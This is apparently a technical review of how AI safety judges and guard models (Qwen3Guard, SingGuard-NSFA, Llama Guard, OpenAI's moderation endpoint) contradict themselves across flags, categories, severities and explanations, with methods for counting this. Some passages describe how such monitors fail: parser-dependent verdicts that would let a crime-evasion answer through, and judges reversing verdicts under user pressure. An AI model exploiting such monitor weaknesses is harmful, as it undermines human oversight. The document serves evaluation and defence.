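Qwen3Guard-Stream judges a response token by token. Writing a report for each token would be slow, so it uses parallel heads. At each token, the shared model produces an internal representation, which a further layer converts into x. From x, one head computes probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, and another computes probabilities for the harm categories. Prompts have their own layer and pair of heads. Within each pair, neither head receives the other's output, so the category head can assign its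 highest probability to violence while the risk head assigns its highest to safe.

The training loss for one prompt, or for one token of a response, is:

L = L_risk + m × L_cat

Here m is 1 if the correct label is unsafe or controversial, and 0 if it is safe. The Qwen Team uses this mask to concentrate category training on texts that raise safety concerns. L_cat therefore contributes nothing on safe text, whatever the category head outputs. If the head gives violence a probability of 0.99 for "Are we still on for lunch on Friday?", training does nothing to correct it. The risk loss on safe text can still change the head's input, x, by training the layer that produces it, but this doesn't push the category verdict towards any particular answer.

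The category head also can't indicate "no harm" by giving every category a low probability, because its softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1. Qwen3Guard has eight harm categories for responses, so if these are the head's only options, at least one must have a probability of 12.5% or more. Even the lunch message would have a most probable harm category.

Adding a "none" option wouldn't help under this loss. For a softmax trained with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to option j's score is p_j − 1 if j is the correct answer and p_j otherwise. On harmful texts "none" is never correct, so its derivative is positive and training lowers its score. On safe texts "none" would be correct, but m is 0, so training doesn't raise the score again.

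The category head learns a conditional probability, the chance of each kind of harm given that the text is harmful. Suppose the risk head gives a text a 2% chance of being harmful, and the category head gives violence 90%. The chance that the text is both harmful and violent is then 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%, and the two heads are consistent. An auditor who took the 90% as a verdict of "violence" would count a contradiction on nearly every safe text, but these contradictions would result from the training method rather than from errors in judgment.

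The Qwen Team's rule for responses is to flag a response once two consecutive tokens are classified as unsafe or controversial, and to take the category from the later token. A response that is never flagged gets no category, so the final report can't contain a contradiction like "safe, violence".

When safe text is wrongly flagged as unsafe, however, the category head still assigns it a category, despite having had no category training on safe text. The second label in "unsafe, violent" is not extra evidence of harm, because the head would name a category for any harmless text that was flagged. The Qwen Team tested the categories only on unsafe prompts and responses, so the results can't show how the head behaves on false alarms.

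### Independent heads on a frozen model

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard against attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection and credential theft. The guard has one head for each broad type of risk, with five for user queries and two for agent responses. The team fine-tuned a language model to write risk analyses, froze its parameters, and then trained each head separately on the model's representation of the last token.

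Unlike Qwen3Guard-Stream's category head, these heads trained on safe text. The prompt-injection head had 106,265 positive examples and 303,321 negative ones. The negatives were 115,197 general harmless texts, 88,400 harmless texts written to resemble attacks, and attacks of other types. Each head could therefore learn to return a negative result for both harmless messages and risks covered by another head.

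Because the heads are independent, a developer can add, remove or retrain one without changing the others' scores. Extra heads also add little time. When the team copied the five query heads 10,000 times, the total time per query rose from about 45 to 54 milliseconds.

The guard has no separate flag head. In the team's evaluation, the flag is unsafe if any head's score exceeds 0.5, so it can't conflict with categories read at the same threshold. But operators can choose a threshold for each risk, and unequal thresholds can still produce a contradictory result such as "safe, credential theft".

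A flag derived this way inherits every head's false alarms. If each of K heads wrongly fires on a share f of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, the flag is wrong on this share of them:

1 − (1 − f)^K

If f is 1%, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% with five heads and 39.5% with fifty. The rate would be lower if the heads' errors overlapped. Copying heads to measure speed doesn't test how much the errors of different heads overlap, because identical heads make identical mistakes.

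Independent heads also can't use one another's outputs to determine which risks to name. The same guard has a slower mode that writes an analysis followed by a list of risks. For the largest model, the flag's F1 on queries was nearly the same in both modes, at 96.4 for the heads and 97.0 for the written report. Averaged across individual risk types, precision was 80.9 for the heads and 90.6 for the written report, while recall was 95.7 and 92.4. The heads named more risks that weren't there. Independence may be part of the reason, but the modes also differ in their training data and in whether the model reasons before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

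An operator who runs both modes on a text gets two reports. The team suggests screening traffic with the heads and examining flagged cases with the written analysis. If the heads flag a query but the written analysis lists no risk, the two reports contradict each other, even though each is coherent on its own.

Replaceable heads also make it easier to combine different policies in one model. The team also trained its heads on a frozen Llama Guard 3, which then outperformed every other outside guard on the team's benchmarks. Llama Guard's text output covers harmful content and the new heads cover attacks on agents, so a "safe" verdict in the text and a "resource abuse" label from a head can both be correct.

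### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns an overall flag, a yes/no flag for each category and a score for each category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, lists these outputs but doesn't state that the overall flag follows from the category flags, or what score turns a category flag on. OpenAI's API reference defines the overall flag so that it must follow from the category flags, but doesn't show how the software computes it. Only real outputs, including those that users have reported, can test whether the software follows this definition.

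OpenAI's moderation guide defines each field separately. The overall flag is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful, and a category flag is true if the model flags that category as violated. OpenAI warns that model upgrades may require developers to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores. A developer who sets custom thresholds for the categories but keeps OpenAI's overall flag could therefore see new contradictions after an upgrade, without changing any code.

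The 2026 document's definitions mostly imply the subcategory rule. "Harassment/threatening", for example, is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. But the document doesn't guarantee that the flags or scores will follow the definitions. It reports separately for each category how well the model ranks texts, so the model could rank texts well for a subcategory and still flag it without its parent.

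The input types, at least, don't create such cases. Some categories accept only text and others accept both text and images, but each parent category accepts every type of input that its subcategories accept.

In an earlier OpenAI model, a subcategory could appear without its parent. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with eight separate heads, five for broad categories and three for severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. Separate heads reduced interference between categories better than one network with eight outputs. However, the architecture doesn't keep the score for graphic violence at or below the score for violence. The 2026 document cites this paper for its account of data and evaluation, but that doesn't establish that the current model, which also accepts images, has the same heads.

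### The designs compared

In the table, "impossible" means the design rules out the contradiction or lacks a field that the rule needs. "Possible" means nothing in the published design prevents the contradiction, whether or not anyone has observed it. "Undocumented" means the published material doesn't show whether the design allows it. The entries apply when there is one policy, the report is complete and the parser reads it correctly.

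| Design | Category rule | Severity rule | Subcategory rule | Reason rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Possible | Impossible: no severity field | Impossible: no subcategories | Impossible: no written reason |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Possible | Impossible: one field gives both flag and severity | Impossible: no subcategories | Impossible: no written reason |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, raw heads | Possible | Impossible: one head gives both flag and severity | Impossible: no subcategories | Impossible: no written reason |
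| OmniGuard | Possible | Impossible: no severity field | Impossible: no subcategories | Possible |
| AdaGuard | Impossible: flag derived from the list of violated rules | Impossible: no severity field | Undocumented | Possible |
| SentGuard | Possible | Possible | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| SingGuard-NSFA, heads | Impossible if flag and categories share thresholds | Impossible: no severity field | Impossible: heads report only broad risk types | Impossible: no written reason |
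| SingGuard-NSFA, written report | Impossible: flag derived from the list of risks | Impossible: no severity field | Impossible: lists only broad risk types | Possible |
| OpenAI's 2022 model | Undocumented | Impossible: no severity field | Possible | Impossible: no written reason |
| OpenAI's current endpoint | Undocumented: excluded by definition, but the mechanism is unpublished | Impossible: scores express confidence, not severity | Undocumented | Impossible: no written reason |

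## Counts of contradictions within a single output

No one appears to have published how often a safety judge's flag contradicts its category or its severity level. None of the works described so far reports how often judges name a subcategory without its parent. The existing counts concern the reason rule and come from models that grade medical answers, scientific answers and computer code. Among safety judges, the nearest equivalent is ConsisGuard, a guard model whose training targets a gap between its reasoning and its verdict.

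### An audit of explanations against verdicts

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited two judges that grade answers to open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious". In the standard setup, the judge takes one criterion at a time, writes an explanation and then returns true or false for whether the answer meets it. The answers came from two small chatbots during training on medical and scientific questions. There are eight settings, one for each combination of chatbot, judge and subject.

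A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, received the answer and the criterion and audited whether the judge's explanation logically supported its verdict. Under the auditor's prompt, the explanation for a true verdict had to support every required part of the criterion. The explanation for a false verdict only had to identify one part that the answer missed, contradicted or covered insufficiently. The auditor also had to reject any explanation too vague to support its verdict, so the audit's inconsistency rate includes vague explanations as well as outright conflicts. A vague explanation breaks the reason rule but is not evidence that the verdict is wrong.

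The paper plots the rates as bar charts and compares the settings in words. When the judges gave a score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, their explanations supported the verdict less often in seven of the eight settings. This comparison is hard to interpret because the auditor used a different prompt for scores. Under that prompt, the auditor had to allow small variations in partial scores but object if the explanation was missing, contradicted the score, described a materially different degree of success or was too vague to justify the number.

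Putting the verdict before the explanation raised consistency in seven of eight settings. A judge that has already written "true" can fit its explanation to that word, much as OmniGuard learned to write critiques for labels it had already given. The higher consistency didn't come at an obvious cost in accuracy, since the verdict-first order was the most accurate of the three formats tested in five of eight settings. (The third format had no explanation.)

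When the judges graded all of a question's criteria in one call, consistency fell substantially for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while for GPT-OSS-20B it rose in some cases and fell in others. Qwen also returned "true" more often in this format, which may explain part of its drop, because the auditor's test is stricter for true verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues report no human check on the auditor, so an unknown share of the inconsistencies may be the auditor's mistakes. This is a particular problem when comparing the two judges, because one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same model family as the auditor. The effect of moving the verdict is more reliable, because the judge, the criteria and the auditor's instructions stay the same.

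### Contradictions in code review

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) counted how often models' explanations contradicted their verdicts. They gave five models a correct and a buggy version of each of more than 700 short Python functions, and asked whether the code met its written requirements. Two of their prompts asked for an explanation, and one of those also asked for a fix. GPT-4o was told not to judge the code itself, and labelled each explanation as consistent with the verdict, contradictory or unclear.

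GPT-4o found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, 98 in those of Llama 3.1 8B, 147 in those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 158 in those of Mistral Small 3.1. Each model reviewed over 1,400 pieces of code under two prompts, producing more than 2,800 outputs, so the contradiction rates are roughly 2% to 6%. The rates would be higher if GPT-4o checked only the outputs with an explanation, because the prompt that asked for a fix requested an explanation only after a "no".

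Labeling unclear explanations separately from contradictory ones greatly changes the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini. Across both prompts, GPT-4o had 63 explanations that were either contradictory or unclear, and Gemini had 313, about five times as many. Counting only contradictions, Gemini had 2.4 times as many. Zhang and colleagues' audit can't separate contradictory explanations from unclear ones because its auditor returned only "consistent" or "inconsistent".

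Jin and Chen also report that in 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict was "no" but the explanation read as though the code was correct. They conclude that GPT-4o tends to reject code while giving supportive explanations. However, GPT-4o's published error rates imply that about 88% of all its verdicts were "no", so most of its contradictions would involve a "no" even if its explanations contradicted "no" and "yes" verdicts at the same rate. About 2% of its "no" verdicts and 1% of its "yes" verdicts had contradictory explanations, and the 1% figure is based on only four cases.

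This can't explain Gemini's pattern. About 37% of its verdicts were "yes", but these accounted for 88% of its contradictions. About one "yes" in eight came with an explanation that described a fault in the code, while only about one "no" in a hundred contradicted its explanation. The equivalent for a safety judge would be a "safe" flag with a reason that describes a threat, which is more dangerous than the reverse if software reads only the flag.

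These counts also had no human check, and GPT-4o was both the evaluator and one of the models evaluated. They show that capable models sometimes give reasoning that contradicts their own verdicts, but a rate measured on code review can't be applied to judgments of harmful text.

### Individual cases from guard models

*THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of guard models' outputs on BeaverTails, a safety dataset of prompts and responses. In one, a user asks how to leave no evidence when committing a crime, and the chatbot gives advice. Llama Guard 2 writes "unsafe" and the category code S6, then repeats "safe" over and over. A program that searches the output for "unsafe" would block this exchange, but one that reads the last label would let it through, and would record "safe, S6" if it also kept the category.

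In another case, Llama Guard 3, prompted with a few worked examples, writes "unsafe" on the first line and again on the second, where the category should be. An auditor could count this as an "unsafe" verdict with no category or as a malformed output.

A third output has a mismatch that the four consistency rules would miss. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a general-purpose model, labels advice on dodging subway fares unsafe and assigns it to a category covering violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. Its explanation casts doubt on the relevance of violence and presents fare-dodging as theft, a form of financial crime. The explanation supports the flag, so the reason rule holds, but much of it supports a category the output doesn't list. An auditor checking routing would need another rule requiring the reason to support the category.

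Wen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures and give no count of similar ones. They say that Llama Guard 2 sometimes produces conflicting outputs and that the Llama Guard models occasionally fail to give a definite classification, but they give no rate for either problem. The examples show that conflicting outputs occur, but the rate could be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

Posts on OpenAI's forum about its moderation endpoint are weaker evidence because they are unverified anecdotes. One user reports that categories came back true while the overall flag stayed false. If the report is accurate, that output broke the category rule, which is strict under OpenAI's definition of the flag. Other users report that the endpoint flagged a low score or didn't flag a moderate one. Neither is necessarily a contradiction, because each category may have its own threshold. For example, with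 thresholds of 0.2 for self-harm and 0.6 for violence, a self-harm score of 0.25 would be flagged and a violence score of 0.5 would not.

### Why counts are scarce

Guard models return different fields, so researchers usually compare them only on the field they share, the flag. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares its guard with six others this way on nine benchmarks. In such a comparison, any category that a guard names does not affect its score, even if it contradicts the flag.

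GLiGuard's software also changes the safe/unsafe flag before scoring. The model classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and separately predicts harm categories and jailbreak strategies (ways of tricking a chatbot into harmful answers). Under the published rules, any category or strategy other than "benign" changes the flag to unsafe. An output of "safe, violence" therefore becomes "unsafe, violence", and the final report no longer shows the contradiction. An output of "unsafe, benign" stays contradictory because the rules never change an unsafe flag to safe. An auditor who saw only the final reports would find just the second kind of contradiction and could wrongly conclude that the model never makes the first.

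Some researchers do score the other fields, but only on items where a contradiction can't appear. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes a guard for household robots that takes an image and a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip, and reports whether the action is risky, the type of risk and the hazard. Choi and colleagues score the type and hazard only when the action is risky and the guard has labelled it risky. If the guard returned "not risky, electrical risk", they would not score the type.

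The same practice leaves out the risk types that a guard names in false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the comparison, called 83.3% of the harmless scenes risky. When Choi and colleagues gave a guard's output to models that plan a robot's actions, the planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time if the risk type and hazard were both correct, and 28.4% if both were wrong.

Checking the fields against each other would often be easy. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for images and text that returns one of five safety levels and a category, which can be "none". In the training labels, "none" goes with the safest level and every other level has a harm category, so software could check every output for the same pairing.

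A combined score can also hide contradictions. Wen and colleagues score most of the guards they compare as correct on an unsafe item only if both the flag and the category are right. "Unsafe, wrong category", "unsafe, no category" and "safe, no category" therefore all count as the same error, although only the second is a contradiction.

Other studies group contradictory outputs with other unusable ones. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests models that classify security threats using a standard scheme called STRIDE. Some outputs had explanations that contradicted the label, and the paper classes these as invalid because the intended answer was unclear. This reasonably avoids guessing, but the invalid-output rate also includes truncated answers and labels outside the scheme, so it doesn't measure contradictions alone.

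Some outputs can't contradict each other because one is computed from the other. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health conversations, the prediction is "harmful" exactly when the severity is 2 or more. Some published figures also have misleading names. The "conflict rate" in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, is the share of items on which a judge's flag differs from the reference label. This is an error rate, and a judge could score zero on it even if its outputs contradicted each other on every item.

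### How to count contradictions

In this hypothetical example, a judge has returned 10,200 reports, each with a flag, a category field and a severity from 1 to 5.

The auditor should write down the rules and thresholds before looking at the outputs, because an auditor who has seen the count may be tempted to reclassify an awkward rule as a mere expectation. Here the policy makes the category rule and the severity rule strict, with the severity threshold at 2. The count should use the model's outputs saved before any override rule changed them.

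Next, the auditor sets aside reports that the parser can't read. There are 200 of these, which gives a parse-failure rate of 2.0% and leaves 10,000 readable reports:

| Category and severity | Flag: safe | Flag: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No category, severity 1 | 9,410 | 10 |
| Category named, severity 1 | 50 | 15 |
| No category, severity above 1 | 20 | 35 |
| Category named, severity above 1 | 20 | 440 |
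| Total | 9,500 | 500 |

Only the 9,410 reports with no sign of harm and the 440 with every sign of it are coherent. The other 150 break at least one rule, so the contradiction rate is 1.5%, and at least that share of reports contain an error. If the auditor had recorded the parse failures as "unsafe, no category", the rate would have been 3.4%, and most of the apparent contradictions would have been formatting problems.

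The results by rule and by flag are:

| Rule broken | All reports | Reports flagged safe | Reports flagged unsafe | Expected if the fields were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | 115 (1.15%) | 70 (0.7%) | 45 (9.0%) | 9.7% |
| Severity rule | 65 (0.65%) | 40 (0.4%) | 25 (5.0%) | 9.6% |
| At least one | 150 (1.5%) | 90 (0.9%) | 60 (12.0%) | 14.6% |

The first two rows add up to more than the third because 30 reports break both rules. Overall, 1.5% of reports contradict themselves, but the rate is about one in eight for "unsafe" reports, which are the ones human reviewers see, and less than one in a hundred for "safe" reports. The overall rate therefore depends on the share of reports flagged unsafe. If that share were half and the rate for each flag stayed the same, the overall rate would be 6.5%.

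The last column gives the contradiction rate for a judge whose fields have nothing to do with each other. Let u be the share of reports flagged unsafe and a the share that name a category. If the fields were unrelated, the rate of category-rule violations would be:

c₀ = u(1 − a) + (1 − u)a

In the example, u is 5% and a is 5.25%, so c₀ is 9.7%. The observed rate of 1.15% is far lower, so the flag and the category are closely related. Comparing the observed rate with the expected rate matters most when harm is rare. If a judge flagged 1% of texts at random and separately named a category for 1% at random, its outputs would contradict each other on only 1.98% of texts, which could be mistaken for a good result without the expected rate.

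The auditor can express the comparison as 1 − c/c₀, where c is the observed rate. This is chance-corrected agreement between two fields of one judge's output rather than between two judges. The value is 0.88 for the category rule in the example and about 0 for the random judge.

A small sample may contain no contradictions even if the judge sometimes produces them. If an auditor checks 500 unsafe reports and finds no contradictions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

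The reason rule also requires an evaluator, either a person or another model, to read the explanations. Suppose that 2% of explanations contradict their verdicts, and that the evaluator catches 90% of these but also wrongly objects to 3% of the rest. It will report a contradiction rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. To estimate the evaluator's two error rates, people have to check a sample of both the explanations it accepted and those it rejected. Choi and colleagues ran a broadly similar check on GPT-4o, which they used to grade the hazard descriptions, and found a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 with human annotators.

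## Experiments that ask one judge for its verdict in different forms

Few studies count contradictions within a single output, but several research teams have asked one judge for related verdicts in separate calls and checked whether the answers were consistent. An experimenter might send the debt threat once with the instruction "answer safe or unsafe" and again with "rate the harm from 1 to 5". If the judge answers "safe" to the first prompt and 4 to the second, the answers break the severity rule. At least one of them is wrong, provided that the same policy applies to both prompts.

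The resulting mismatch rate doesn't measure how often the judge's reports contradict themselves, because the judge gives the flag and the severity in separate calls and so can't adjust the severity to match the flag.

### What random sampling and wording add

Most judges' outputs are partly random. Suppose a judge calls the debt threat unsafe in 80% of runs and, in separate calls, rates it above 1 in 80% of runs. The two answers conflict 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though the judge is equally likely to treat the threat as unsafe in either format. If the same judge wrote the severity after the flag and always matched it, the contradiction rate would be zero, but 20% of its reports would be wrong in both fields.

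An experimenter can separate the two effects by also repeating each format. Let p be the probability of a harmful verdict in one format and q the probability in the other. The disagreement between formats exceeds the average disagreement between repeats of one format by:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the two formats disagree 44% of the time. Repeated runs of the same format disagree 40% of the time on average, so the change of format accounts for only 4 percentage points of the disagreement.

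Some variation remains even at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, that setting cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A new format also needs a new prompt, and wording alone can change verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Even among three prompts that had the same structure and differed only in how they worded the judge's expert role, the gap reached 20.1 points. Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't tell which prompt was most accurate. But if each response has one correct label, at least one prompt mislabelled at least 12%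 of the responses, because any true rate is at least 12 points away from either 13.3% or 37.5%.

### Scores against comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that judges gave to single answers with their choices between pairs of answers. The judges assessed general quality, such as helpfulness and accuracy, not safety. The test covered about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and, in separate calls, picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the two runs disagreed.

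Under their definition, a pair of answers shows score-comparison inconsistency if the higher-scoring answer doesn't win the comparison, or if the scores are equal but one answer still wins.

The researchers also looked for comparisons that don't fit into any ranking. In a preference cycle, the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but doesn't prefer X to Z. They also counted cases in which the judge ties X with Y and Y with Z, but prefers one of X and Z to the other. The violation rate is the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one of these patterns. A set of four contains four trios and a set of five contains ten, so the same judge has a higher violation rate on sets of five.

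| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts: before, after | Sets of four with a violation: before, after | Sets of five with a violation: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7%, 29.2% | 32.4%, 8.1% | 54.7%, 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7%, 23.8% | 20.3%, 3.8% | 37.0%, 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3%, 14.9% | 7.2%, 1.9% | 15.2%, 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0%, 22.6% | 11.7%, 2.8% | 24.3%, 6.0% |

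The "after" figures come from a method that uses the judge's probabilities for all possible verdicts. For scores, the judge rates on a finer scale, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. In one published example on the five-point scale, the judge gives a travel article a 3 with probability 0.62 and a 4 with probability 0.38. The weighted average is 3.38, while an ordinary score would be 3 or 4.

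In that example, two draws of the score would differ 47% of the time even if the judge kept the same explanation. Wang and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 1, which preserves this sampling randomness, and they didn't correct their conflict rates for the disagreement that repeating one format would produce.

For comparisons, the method adds each verdict's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives X, Y and a tie probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one order, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the other. If each run returned its most probable verdict, the usual procedure would record a tie, because X wins once and Y wins once. The sums are 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the new method picks X.

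Violations in sets of four fell by 73% to 81%, a much larger relative drop than for score-comparison conflicts. Most of the original violations involved ties, and the method breaks many ties. Agreement with the human-checked comparisons also rose by 1 to 7 points. However, that measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the correct answer has a winner, so breaking ties could raise agreement without improving the judge's accuracy in picking winners.

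In a smaller experiment on 120 questions, judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons on 52.2% of pairs before the new method and 41.5% after it, so conflicts were common even when both prompts named the same criterion. The rate was higher than in the main test, but the questions and answers were also different, so the narrower criteria may not be the cause.

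### Two answers that both score 4

Suppose a judge gives answer X a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives answer Y a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. If the judge prefers X in a direct comparison, Wang and colleagues count the pair as inconsistent.

A judge can give two items the same score and still rank one above the other without contradicting itself, because each score on a coarse scale covers a range of quality or severity. For example, it can put a threat to break someone's hands and a threat to burn down their shop at severity level 4, and still rank the second as worse. Equal scores would strictly imply a tie only if the policy defined each level so that everything in it was equally bad.

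In a reversal, by contrast, at least one verdict must be wrong if both prompts ask about the same quality. For example, if X scores 5 and Y scores 3, those scores and a preference for Y can't both be right. Unequal scores with a tie fall in between, because a judge that picks whichever answer it reads first will have its preferences recorded as ties. The published conflict rates combine all of these cases, so unlike a count of reversals, they aren't lower bounds on error.

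A finer scale removes only some of the conflict, which suggests that equal scores are not the only source. With a 100-point scale, the conflict rate fell from 29.7% to 24.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.0% to 24.0% for GPT-4o. Part of the remaining conflict may be an artefact of the finer scale. Two answers that both scored 4 and tied in the comparison were consistent, but if their scores become 4.41 and 4.40, the tie counts as a conflict. Wang and colleagues therefore let the user set a tolerance within which two scores count as equal, and they recommend a small positive value.

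Ties explain most apparent ranking failures too. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. No judge produced measurable numbers of full cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. By far the most common pattern was two ties followed by a preference, in which X ties with Y, Y ties with Z and X beats Z. It occurred in 3.6% to 29.3% of trios. These verdicts can be correct, because X may be slightly better than Y, and Y slightly better than Z, with only the larger difference between X and Z being big enough for the judge to detect.

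The judges also changed their choices mostly on close pairs. When the order of the two readability texts was reversed, Gemma 3 12B kept its choice for 57% of the pairs that teachers had rated closest and 96% of those rated furthest apart. An overall score that weights every pair equally therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how inconsistent a judge's comparisons are by counting the fewest that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs at least one change. If a correct ranking exists, at least this many comparisons are wrong, by the same argument that applies to the minimum number of changes needed to make a safety report coherent.

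### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* compared scores with choices over repeated trials. For each of 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models compared a pair of answers 50 times, with the option of declaring a tie, and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The comparisons were often far more decisive. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 comparisons on 8 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10.

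The paper concludes that comparisons can make differences in quality look larger than they are. Its significance test doesn't establish this, because it measures whether one set of answers outscored the other across all 29 tasks. If the judge prefers the first answer on some tasks and the second on others, the gaps cancel out.

Another possible explanation is that noise in the scores can hide a small preference. Repeated scores for one answer typically varied by about 0.6 points (one standard deviation). With 50 scores per answer, the standard error of the gap between two averages is about 0.12, so a gap of 0.36 on one task would be three standard errors and would probably reflect a real preference. With one score per answer, the standard error is about 0.85, and the same gap would be indistinguishable from noise. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at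 the top of the scale to separate them. A judge can therefore repeatedly choose the same answer and still score the two almost equally without being inconsistent.

Some of the decisiveness may reflect the order of the answers or GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing, rather than quality. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks. The paper describes answer A as the one shown first, but GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers labelled A, so the paper can't fully separate the two effects.

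### A safe/unsafe prompt and a 1-to-5 prompt

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, more closely matches safety judging. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google on six datasets, three of which concern safety (WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF). The researchers took 100 items, mostly chosen to be borderline, from each safety dataset. The models judged these items once as safe or unsafe and once on a 1-to-5 scale.

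For WildGuard, both prompts contain the same safety policy. The scale runs from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Level 2 is for responses that raise minor concerns but are not harmful overall, while level 4 requires a clear violation. So "unsafe" with a 2, or "safe" with a 4, would be a contradiction. Level 3 doesn't clearly match either label, because it is titled "Moderately Unsafe" but defined as a case where a reasonable reviewer could argue for either. An auditor would have to decide how to treat it before comparing the two formats.

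The study measures how often each format's verdict changes from its starting point. The table covers three of the study's tests: ten repeats at temperature 0, up to ten rounds of "Are you sure?", and up to ten rounds in which the user claims that three independent reviewers reached the opposite verdict.

| Dataset | Repeats: safe/unsafe, 1-to-5 | "Are you sure?": safe/unsafe, 1-to-5 | Invented reviewers: safe/unsafe, 1-to-5 |
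|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 6.4%, 1.6% | 28.0%, 11.9% | 29.0%, 39.5% |
| AEGIS | 9.0%, 4.3% | 33.4%, 13.6% | 30.7%, 48.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.2%, 1.8% | 19.4%, 11.6% | 44.0%, 39.1% |

The 1-to-5 format looks steadier in the first two tests, but the researchers count a change on that scale only if the score moves by at least two levels. A judge that went from 2 to 3 would count as stable, even if an operator flagged everything from 3 upwards. This stricter rule may explain some or all of the difference. It can't explain why the 1-to-5 verdicts changed more often on WildGuard and AEGIS when the user invented three reviewers, because it reduces the number of changes counted.

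The direction of the changes also differed between formats. On HH-RLHF, 61% of changes in the safe/unsafe format were towards "unsafe", compared with 22% on the 1-to-5 scale. This difference doesn't by itself show a bias in either format, because most of the challenges argued against the judge's starting verdict, and a format that started with more harmful verdicts had more that could change towards safe.

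None of these rates measures how often a judge called an item safe in one format and scored it 4 or 5 in the other. Measuring this would require matching the two starting verdicts item by item.

Matching scores to verdicts also requires the right threshold, and the middle of the scale may be the wrong choice. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, had three models rate their concern about chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and compared the results with parents' labels. Without worked examples in the prompt, a rule that flagged a response when most models scored it 3 or higher matched the parents' labels 73.9% of the time. A rule that flagged it when a weighted average of the scores reached 1.1 matched them 78.1% of the time. The two rules also combine the models differently, so the threshold isn't the only change. Still, an auditor who assumed that "unacceptable" starts at 3 could mistake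 many compatible verdicts for contradictions.

### Six criteria under translation

An experiment can also keep the form of the question fixed and change the language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues started with 356 queries, 300 about regulated advice or automated decisions and 56 about violence and other overt harms. They used GPT-4o-mini to write a response to each query and Google Translate to translate the queries and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Each of the six judges returned its six yes/no verdicts in one call, with a separate call for each language.

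The table shows how often three of the judges gave the same verdict in two languages on the advice and decision queries. The number in brackets is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Command-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 87.3% (0.46) | 80.0% (0.58) | 98.7% (0.09) |
| Helpfulness | 91.8% (0.34) | 92.8% (0.77) | 89.0% (0.45) |
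| Refusal | 99.9% (0.86) | 99.4% (0.16) | 99.9% (0.00) |
| Warnings | 97.9% (0.83) | 99.3% (0.80) | 70.3% (0.39) |
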